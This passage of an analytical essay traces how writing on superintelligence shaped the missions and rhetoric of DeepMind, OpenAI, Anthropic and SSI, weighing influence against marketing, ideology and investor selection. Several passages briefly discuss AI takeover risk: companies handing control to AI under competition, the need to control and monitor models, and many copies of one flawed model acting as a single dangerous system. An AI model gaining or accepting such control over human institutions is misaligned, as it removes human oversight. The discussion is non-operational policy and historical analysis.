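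In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman told Fortune that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it followed human intent. This condition is stronger than anything in the earlier mission statements because it names something the company wouldn't do. OpenAI's pauses that summer give it some credibility, though OpenAI would still judge whether its own case was credible.

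In November, Altman and Brockman rejected the idea of gradually handing control to AI, and Altman said it would be very bad if companies treated the next four years like the last four (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). He acknowledged that competition could push companies into handing over control unintentionally. In February he had said that a superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me" (Dataquest's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*). If he is right, a firm that keeps a human in charge will do worse than one that doesn't, and competition will tempt some firms to put AI in charge.

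In a sequel published the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds on a pair of dice. This is a reasonable defence of taking part in AI development, but it applies to slowing down as well, because human choices also help determine the pace.

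### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the US government had adopted the companies' term "superintelligence". The podcaster Shapira, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, calls the field "newly-rebranded" and links to a White House executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

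The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An external auditor could do some of the work of Amodei's embedded evaluators, but only with similar access to the training process. None of the measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" it. They also don't restrict ownership, so a company could follow all of them and still end up with most of the market.

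### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years before founding his own company, thinks the others are taking the wrong approach. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works, and his company is trying to build systems that do. He also dislikes the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that only looks general to humans.

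The mathematics results of 2026 are evidence against the claim that language models can't reason. They are much weaker evidence against LeCun's main argument, since mathematics is where a system can go furthest without understanding the physical world. Altman partly agrees with LeCun about what current models lack. He told O'Shaughnessy that they can't learn continuously as they work or carry out complex physical tasks on their own. He still thought AGI was very close because he expected those gaps to close soon, while LeCun thinks closing them requires a different kind of system.

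If LeCun is right, the companies with superintelligence missions own a very useful product and many data centres, but their lead in language models is little evidence that they will build the first superintelligence. That would weaken both the build-first claim and the capture claim, but barely affect the everything-else claim. LeCun also wants to build machines as intelligent as people, and he hopes to keep them under control by designing them to pursue only goals that satisfy built-in safeguards.

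## How far superintelligence writing explains the rhetoric

Founders who disagree about how to build superintelligence and whether to hurry use much of the same language. Several also knew the same few writers or had read the same book. The writers may have persuaded them, or may only have given them a vocabulary they found useful for other reasons.

### Four steps of absorption

A founder can absorb an idea to different degrees, and each step needs its own kind of evidence:

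1. Meeting the idea. The founder read the book, went to the conference or knew the writer.
2. Using its vocabulary. Public statements are enough to establish this.
3. Accepting its argument. The founder gives the reasons as well as the conclusion, including the inconvenient ones, and ideally did so in private or before the idea was any use to them.
4. Acting on it at a cost. The founder gives up money, control or time that someone who thought the argument false would have kept.

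A founder can use the vocabulary without accepting the argument, and can also reach the argument without having met the writers.

A small calculation shows why the later steps count for more. Suppose that 30 per cent of AI founders accept the argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Of those who accept it, 90 per cent talk about superintelligence. Of the rest, 60 per cent do so too, because it helps them recruit. When a founder uses the word, the chance that they accept the argument is

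(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 39 per cent.

This is barely more than the 30 per cent we would have guessed before the founder spoke. Now suppose that 30 per cent of those who accept the argument give up something valuable because of it, and that only 3 per cent of the others do so for unrelated reasons. If a founder makes that sacrifice, the chance that they accept the argument rises to 81 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a word that helps every founder who uses it, whether or not they accept the argument, will always be weak evidence of what any one of them believes.

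### Legg before DeepMind

Shane Legg has the longest documented history with the idea of any DeepMind founder. He told TIME that he first put a 50 per cent chance on human-level AI by 2028 while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. That was around the turn of the century. He took the forecast seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003, and he still held it in 2023.

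In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, devised. AIXI learns to act as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could learn to do so. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used it to investigate what extremely intelligent machines would be like and what limits buildable ones would face.

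In his last chapter, Legg wrote that he had deliberately chosen a provocative title because researchers treated superintelligence as almost taboo. He then compared brains with computers. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a machine could fill a building. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and the wires on a microchip of the time carried them 4 million times faster. Legg argued that if the brain is essentially a machine, then more intelligent machines are certainly possible, though he granted that people might still be unable to build one.

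Legg titled the final section "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" He concluded that even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future was reason enough to start thinking seriously about them, because the implications for humanity would be immense. Bostrom reasons similarly when he multiplies small changes in risk by enormous stakes.

It is harder to find a debt to Yudkowsky in the thesis. Legg's acknowledgements thank Hutter, his colleagues, his reading group and his mother, but not Yudkowsky. The clearest link is a $10,000 prize that Legg won from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when he finished his doctorate, according to Upcoming's listing for his talk, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2009). Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The prize came after the thesis, so it is evidence of a shared interest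 but not of where Legg's interest came from. Legg himself gives Kurzweil more of the credit.

In a 2011 interview, Legg said AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He also worried that companies or governments might start an arms race if they secretly panicked.

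Legg differed on two points from the writers who had warned about AI. He thought the people who understood the first human-level system would probably make it superhuman themselves, before it began improving its own design. What happened next, he said, "could be very fast, could be impossible". And although he accepted the danger, he did not accept that safety had to come first. When the interviewer asked whether someone should work out how to make AI safe before building it, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet knew how such a system would work. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for building the most capable models.

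### A chess player at Thiel's party

Yudkowsky's institute also mattered to DeepMind through its donors. The investor Peter Thiel gave the institute early funding, according to New Statesman (2025), and paid for its conference, the Singularity Summit. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a profile of Yudkowsky, credits him with introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that he played a role in the introduction.

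Hassabis had been trying to reach Thiel anyway. He spent a year seeking an invitation to speak at the summit, and JPT calls his lecture there an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis later said, according to Business Insider. At a party in Thiel's house, he remarked that good chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though the two have the same nominal value. Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

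These accounts are compatible. Yudkowsky may have made the introduction, while Hassabis prepared for the meeting and won Thiel's attention with chess rather than an argument about extinction. Thiel already believed in AGI, even more fervently than Hassabis did. In a talk at the 2009 summit, Thiel had said that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear. Yudkowsky's circle brought together a founder who wanted to build AGI and an investor who took the idea seriously.

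Keach Hagey covers the same connections in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Wired published an excerpt under the headline *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. The headline is too strong if it means that nothing comparable would have happened otherwise. But the $2.25 million was harder to find in 2010 than it may seem. Merchant cites a count by the research firm CB Insights of $45 million for all AI investment that year, which would make the $2.25 million 5 per cent of the total. Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as AI. For 2015, CB Insights gives $310 million, and an OECD figure in the same report is a hundred times larger.

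People sometimes exaggerate the role of other investors from the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, has pointed out that he did not invest in DeepMind's first round. His fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

### How the warning reached Musk and Altman

Elon Musk met Hassabis in 2012. According to several accounts that Merchant draws on, Hassabis caught his interest by describing the risks AI posed to humanity, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind. The following year Musk argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he thought was too relaxed about AI, and tried to talk Hassabis out of selling DeepMind to Google.

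Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. That August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Later that year, at MIT, he called AI "our biggest existential threat". In February 2015, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman AI was the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic.

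Musk was already worried two years before Bostrom's book came out, so the book can't have given him the idea, though it may well have strengthened it. Altman is better evidence of the book's influence, because his post repeated its reasoning as well as its alarm. By May he was proposing to build the technology himself.

### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced much of the post, in which Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind find funding when few people took the subject seriously. Altman also called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", as DT Next reports, and suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

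Altman and Yudkowsky hardly knew each other. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. In February 2023 Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. TIME thought the pairing unlikely, since Altman's company had built one of the most capable AI systems in existence and Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that such systems could kill everyone. Whatever influence Yudkowsky had on Altman must have come mainly through his writing and through other people.

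Altman is a reliable source on what interested him and his colleagues, but much less so on whether Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to bring about AGI. That claim would rank Yudkowsky above the researchers who made the systems work. Altman also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of AGI, because saying he did the most to bring it about makes his opposition look futile.

Yudkowsky has told the story differently. He has blamed Musk for turning a common problem into a contest by launching OpenAI when, in his view, people in the field were getting along. Both accounts could be right. Yudkowsky's warnings may have made ambitious people interested in AGI, and Musk's launch may then have set them against one another.

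Altman's word "accelerate" covers several effects. Yudkowsky's writing made AGI seem possible, and important enough to devote a career to. His institute brought founders and investors together. The danger he described gave people a reason to build AGI before somebody worse did. Only the last effect depends on his warning. An optimistic book about thinking machines could have had the first effect, as Kurzweil's did on Legg.

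New Statesman treats Yudkowsky's admirers as a reason to distrust him. It lists Thiel's money, Altman's talk of a Nobel Prize, and the joke about Roko's Basilisk that brought Musk and Grimes together. The Basilisk is a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's forum, Less Wrong, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Bad admirers don't make an argument wrong. The joke is still a good example of the first two steps without the third, because two people can enjoy a reference to an idea that neither of them believes.

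### A story for investors and recruits

Merchant offers the main commercial explanation, arguing that OpenAI used AGI as a story to raise money, attract researchers and win press coverage, and that the term appeared most often when the company needed one of these. OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its Charter in 2018, soon after Musk left. When it announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it described AGI as combining the skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". In May 2024, while the actress Scarlett Johansson was accusing OpenAI of copying her voice, the company announced that it was training a model that would bring it closer to AGI.

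The founders thought about their audience. In November 2015 Musk suggested writing OpenAI's launch announcement for the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", with a longer, more technical version for recruits.

If the need for money or good publicity explains the rhetoric, founders should talk about AGI most when that need is greatest, and much less in private. Merchant's examples fit the prediction about timing, but OpenAI has needed money for most of its existence. If two-thirds of its months fell close to a funding round, a restructuring or a scandal, about two-thirds of its statements about AGI would too, even if OpenAI chose the dates at random. A proper test would have to compare how often the company mentions AGI in those months and in quiet ones.

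Merchant also records an exception. OpenAI and Microsoft promised AI that was increasingly "safe, useful, and powerful" when they announced their $10 billion partnership in January 2023, but they didn't mention AGI. The evidence against the second half of the prediction is stronger. In 2017 the founders argued in private about who would control AGI. Sutskever and Brockman needed Musk's money, but they warned him that his plan would let him become a dictator if he chose to, which was unlikely to help them raise it.

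Merchant calls it "immaterial" whether the founders believe in the risks, and adds that many clearly do. On that reading, his explanation is about when founders speak and what their words achieve, so it can apply to founders who sincerely believe in the risks but still choose when to talk about them.

Some actions fit both motives equally well. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison quotes from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, Altman recommended a course of action partly because it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company might want that because it wanted a monopoly, or because it believed Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each new competitor usually makes the race more dangerous.

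Legg's behaviour is difficult to explain as marketing. Most researchers dismissed his forecast for twenty years, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who came to similar views only in 2023. At DeepMind he deliberately told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, and watched how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, worried about her children's future after talking to him. A frightening mission can attract people, but a company that only wanted to fill posts would open with something less likely to put applicants off.

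### An ambition as old as the field

Founders might also have inherited their ambitions from earlier AI researchers, who promised general thinking machines and sought funding for them decades before Bostrom's first book. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Researchers of that period used "AI" to mean roughly what people now call AGI. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he and his colleagues were trying to get money for a 1956 summer study.

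Under this explanation, founders would promise general intelligence and list its uses without mentioning extinction, world domination or the fate of the galaxies. DeepMind's slogan fits that almost exactly. The OpenAI founders' argument about dictatorship doesn't fit, and neither does a remark about the light cone of all future value.

Legg's thesis connects the two traditions. He recounted the early hopes, the failures of the following decade and the loss of funding that researchers call the AI winter, after which any talk of human-level machines met with disapproval. He wanted to revive those hopes, and he thought that achieving them would be one of the most important events in history. That view is closer to Good's than to Simon's prediction about work.

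### A wider ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gave another explanation in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, people in these movements hope to use technology to transcend human limits, or give great moral weight to the very distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and are the reason so many laboratories want to build AGI.

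The journalist Cade Metz seems to be writing a related book, which Davis describes in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* as the story of how an obscure internet ideology has been a driving force behind the people who made DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis is one of Metz's correspondents and sympathises with the ideas, so Metz might describe the book differently.

If founders took on a whole ideology, their other beliefs should come from it too. We would expect them to care about living much longer, enhancing the human body and settling space, and to justify AGI partly as a means to those ends. Some evidence supports this. Musk builds rockets to reach Mars, and someone who had heard Altman speak about his ambitions said Altman had discussed colonising the light cone. However, Altman has no interest in living on Mars, according to a May 2023 Fortune headline,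 though he could still want humanity to spread through space.

In a 2023 reply to an earlier version of the argument, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that the label joins movements that often disagree and treats them as something close to a conspiracy. The label would cover both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the construction of superintelligence, and Altman, who runs a company that is trying to build it. A shared ideology can explain why both men think the subject is so important, but not why only one of them is trying to build superintelligence.

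### Who gets the money

Investors' preferences could explain the rhetoric even if superintelligence writing persuaded no one. If investors prefer founders who promise the most, the founders who become famous will be those who made the largest promises, even if most people in the field are modest.

Suppose 2,000 people start AI companies. Of these, 200 talk about superintelligence and 1,800 talk about ordinary products. Investors fund 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, and do the same again among the survivors in the next round:

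| Stage | Founders who promise superintelligence | Founders who promise products | Share promising superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| After one round | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| After two rounds | 32 | 18 | 64% |

By the end most of the founders talk about superintelligence, although none of them has changed their mind or read a new book.

The selection explanation therefore predicts that founders held their views before anyone paid them to, whereas the marketing explanation allows them to adopt the views afterwards. Selection also predicts a large number of modest founders who raised less. Legg fits the first prediction. The second is hard to check because failed companies leave few mission statements behind, but Merchant's account of the 2010s counts against it. Most of the money went to "narrow" AI companies that promised efficiency in manufacturing and similar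 gains. Investors in general weren't rewarding talk of superintelligence, but a few, such as Thiel and Musk, were, and they had encountered the ideas themselves. In those early years, then, selection worked partly because superintelligence writing had shaped what a handful of rich people wanted to fund.

The explanations can all be partly true because they account for different things. Fundraising helps explain when companies talk about AGI, and the old ambition of AI research explains the promise to solve intelligence. Superintelligence writing is needed mainly to explain what the others don't predict: the fear of extinction, the quarrel over an AGI dictator and the idea that success might be too valuable for any group of investors to own.

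### The four steps applied

The table applies the steps to DeepMind's slogan, OpenAI's founding, Altman's light-cone remark and the mission of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

| Statement | Met the idea | Used the vocabulary | Accepted the argument | Acted at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, "solve intelligence" | Yes, Legg by the early 2000s | Very little | Legg accepted the danger, but the slogan doesn't need it | Some, in the terms of its sale to Google |
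| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Yes, Musk and Altman had both praised Bostrom's book | Yes in private, less at the launch | The danger and the risk of domination, but not the case against racing | Yes, donors gave up any return |
| Altman's remark, 2019 | Yes | Yes | The size of the prize and the problem of who owns it | Little at first, and OpenAI removed the cap when it began to matter |
| SSI, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in its name | That control has to keep ahead of capability | Yes, it has no products to sell |

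The costs are the hardest part to assess, because a sacrifice often pays off later. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which looked like a financial sacrifice, but its pitch to recruits included pay like a start-up's, and several of those recruits now hold shares worth a fortune. Musk's $38 million is a clearer case, since he received no shares for it, though he also tried to gain control of the company it helped create. SSI gives up revenue today, but its founders could still become extremely rich.

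Better evidence comes from moments when a founder risked something for no obvious reward. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk's funding in 2017 by telling him that he might become a dictator. But Brockman's motives are less clear because his notes from that month show he was also wondering how to make $1 billion. It is also unclear what DeepMind's founders gave up by insisting on an ethics board. They gave up money if Google would have paid more without one, but nothing if Google thought the condition was meaningless.

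### What founders kept and what they dropped

Founders didn't accept or reject the older texts whole. They took some ideas, changed others and left out the rest.

| Idea | In the older texts | What founders kept | What they dropped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the stakes | Human survival for Good, and trillions of future lives for Bostrom | Nearly all of it | More talk of growth and discovery, less of future lives |
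| Good's proviso | People can stop inventing only if the machine is docile | Control as a research problem, and as a condition in a few later missions | Rarely part of a slogan |
| Common good principle | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | OpenAI's stated mission, and for six years its profit cap | Nonprofit's claim on all returns above the cap |
| Safety over speed | A tiny cut in existential risk outweighs a very long delay | OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and the pauses of 2026 | Most of it, in favour of building first |
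| A single dominant machine | One project may gain a decisive advantage | OpenAI's early fear of Google | Altman now wants several competing systems |

Hassabis still describes the stakes as vast, but in different terms from the superintelligence writing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. He said people would look back in ten years and realise that they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He uses Vinge's term but keeps much less of the meaning Vinge gave it. A change a hundred times as intense as the Industrial Revolution would be overwhelming, but it would still be an event in economic history, with people around afterwards to look back on it. Hassabis does keep some of the alarm, describing the competition as the most ferocious in history, fearing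 a "race to the bottom" and asking for regulation quick enough to keep pace.

In Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023), Altman recalled that he used to imagine building "this one, extremely capable system", which he said would be inherently very dangerous. By then he expected gradually more powerful tools instead, with billions or trillions of copies helping individual people. He also thought making intelligence and energy much cheaper ought to help poor people more than rich ones.

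That change of mind removes one of Bostrom's worries more completely than the other. If everybody has a copy, no single user can easily dominate the rest. But a trillion copies of one model share the same training, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and the company that trains them can alter every copy it hosts at once. Many copies from one laboratory could therefore behave much like the single system that Altman used to fear.

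Founders readily adopted the ideas that make their work seem important, but were slower to adopt those that would delay it or force them to share the proceeds. Marketing and selection would both produce this pattern, since investors are drawn to grand stakes and put off by long delays. If founders had simply absorbed the arguments, they should have adopted both kinds of ideas about equally often.

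There are respectable reasons, however, for no longer putting safety ahead of speed. Somebody who cares mainly about people now living may prefer to hurry. Legg's chicken-and-egg problem is another reason, and he described it in 2011, when nobody was racing. A principled reason for dropping the nonprofit's claim on the excess returns is harder to find. OpenAI argued that several companies would share the field, but that would only make the claim less likely to matter, not less justified.

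### Whether the laboratories needed the warnings

DeepMind could probably have been founded without the warnings about superintelligence. Legg's interest began with a forecast in Kurzweil's book, and Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. Thiel was keen on AGI, and a robot uprising was not his main worry. But without the whole community around the Singularity Institute, the founders would have had to find another investor for a project that most researchers thought crazy, and they might have started later or settled for something less ambitious.

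OpenAI depended on the warnings much more directly. Altman's case for building AI before Google did makes little sense unless AI is dangerous or its owner will be very powerful. Merchant suspects that Musk was simply jealous of Google's lead. Jealousy might also have produced a rival laboratory, but it would have given OpenAI less reason to be a nonprofit or to promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safer project.

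If the accounts of the 2012 meeting are right, Hassabis himself helped bring about OpenAI, DeepMind's most important competitor. He told Musk how dangerous AI could be, Musk came to distrust both Google and Hassabis, and three years after the meeting Musk helped found OpenAI. Anthropic depended on OpenAI in turn, because its founders were a group there who took the risks seriously enough to leave.

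People would still have developed powerful AI without any of these companies. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google had its own language models before ChatGPT. But according to Merchant, Google held back from releasing a chatbot partly because it feared bad publicity, and it declared a "code red" when ChatGPT succeeded. So the warnings may have started the race several years earlier, through OpenAI, without being necessary for the technology.

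Some people who worry about AI think this was still a good exchange, because AGI might otherwise have come from a trading firm or an ordinary technology company whose leaders had never considered the danger. Legg spent years leading DeepMind's work on keeping AGI safe, and in 2023 he gave himself and others a 70 per cent chance of solving the problem by 2028. A laboratory with no interest in the warnings might not have had a safety team, but it would also have had fewer rivals who thought the future depended on beating it.
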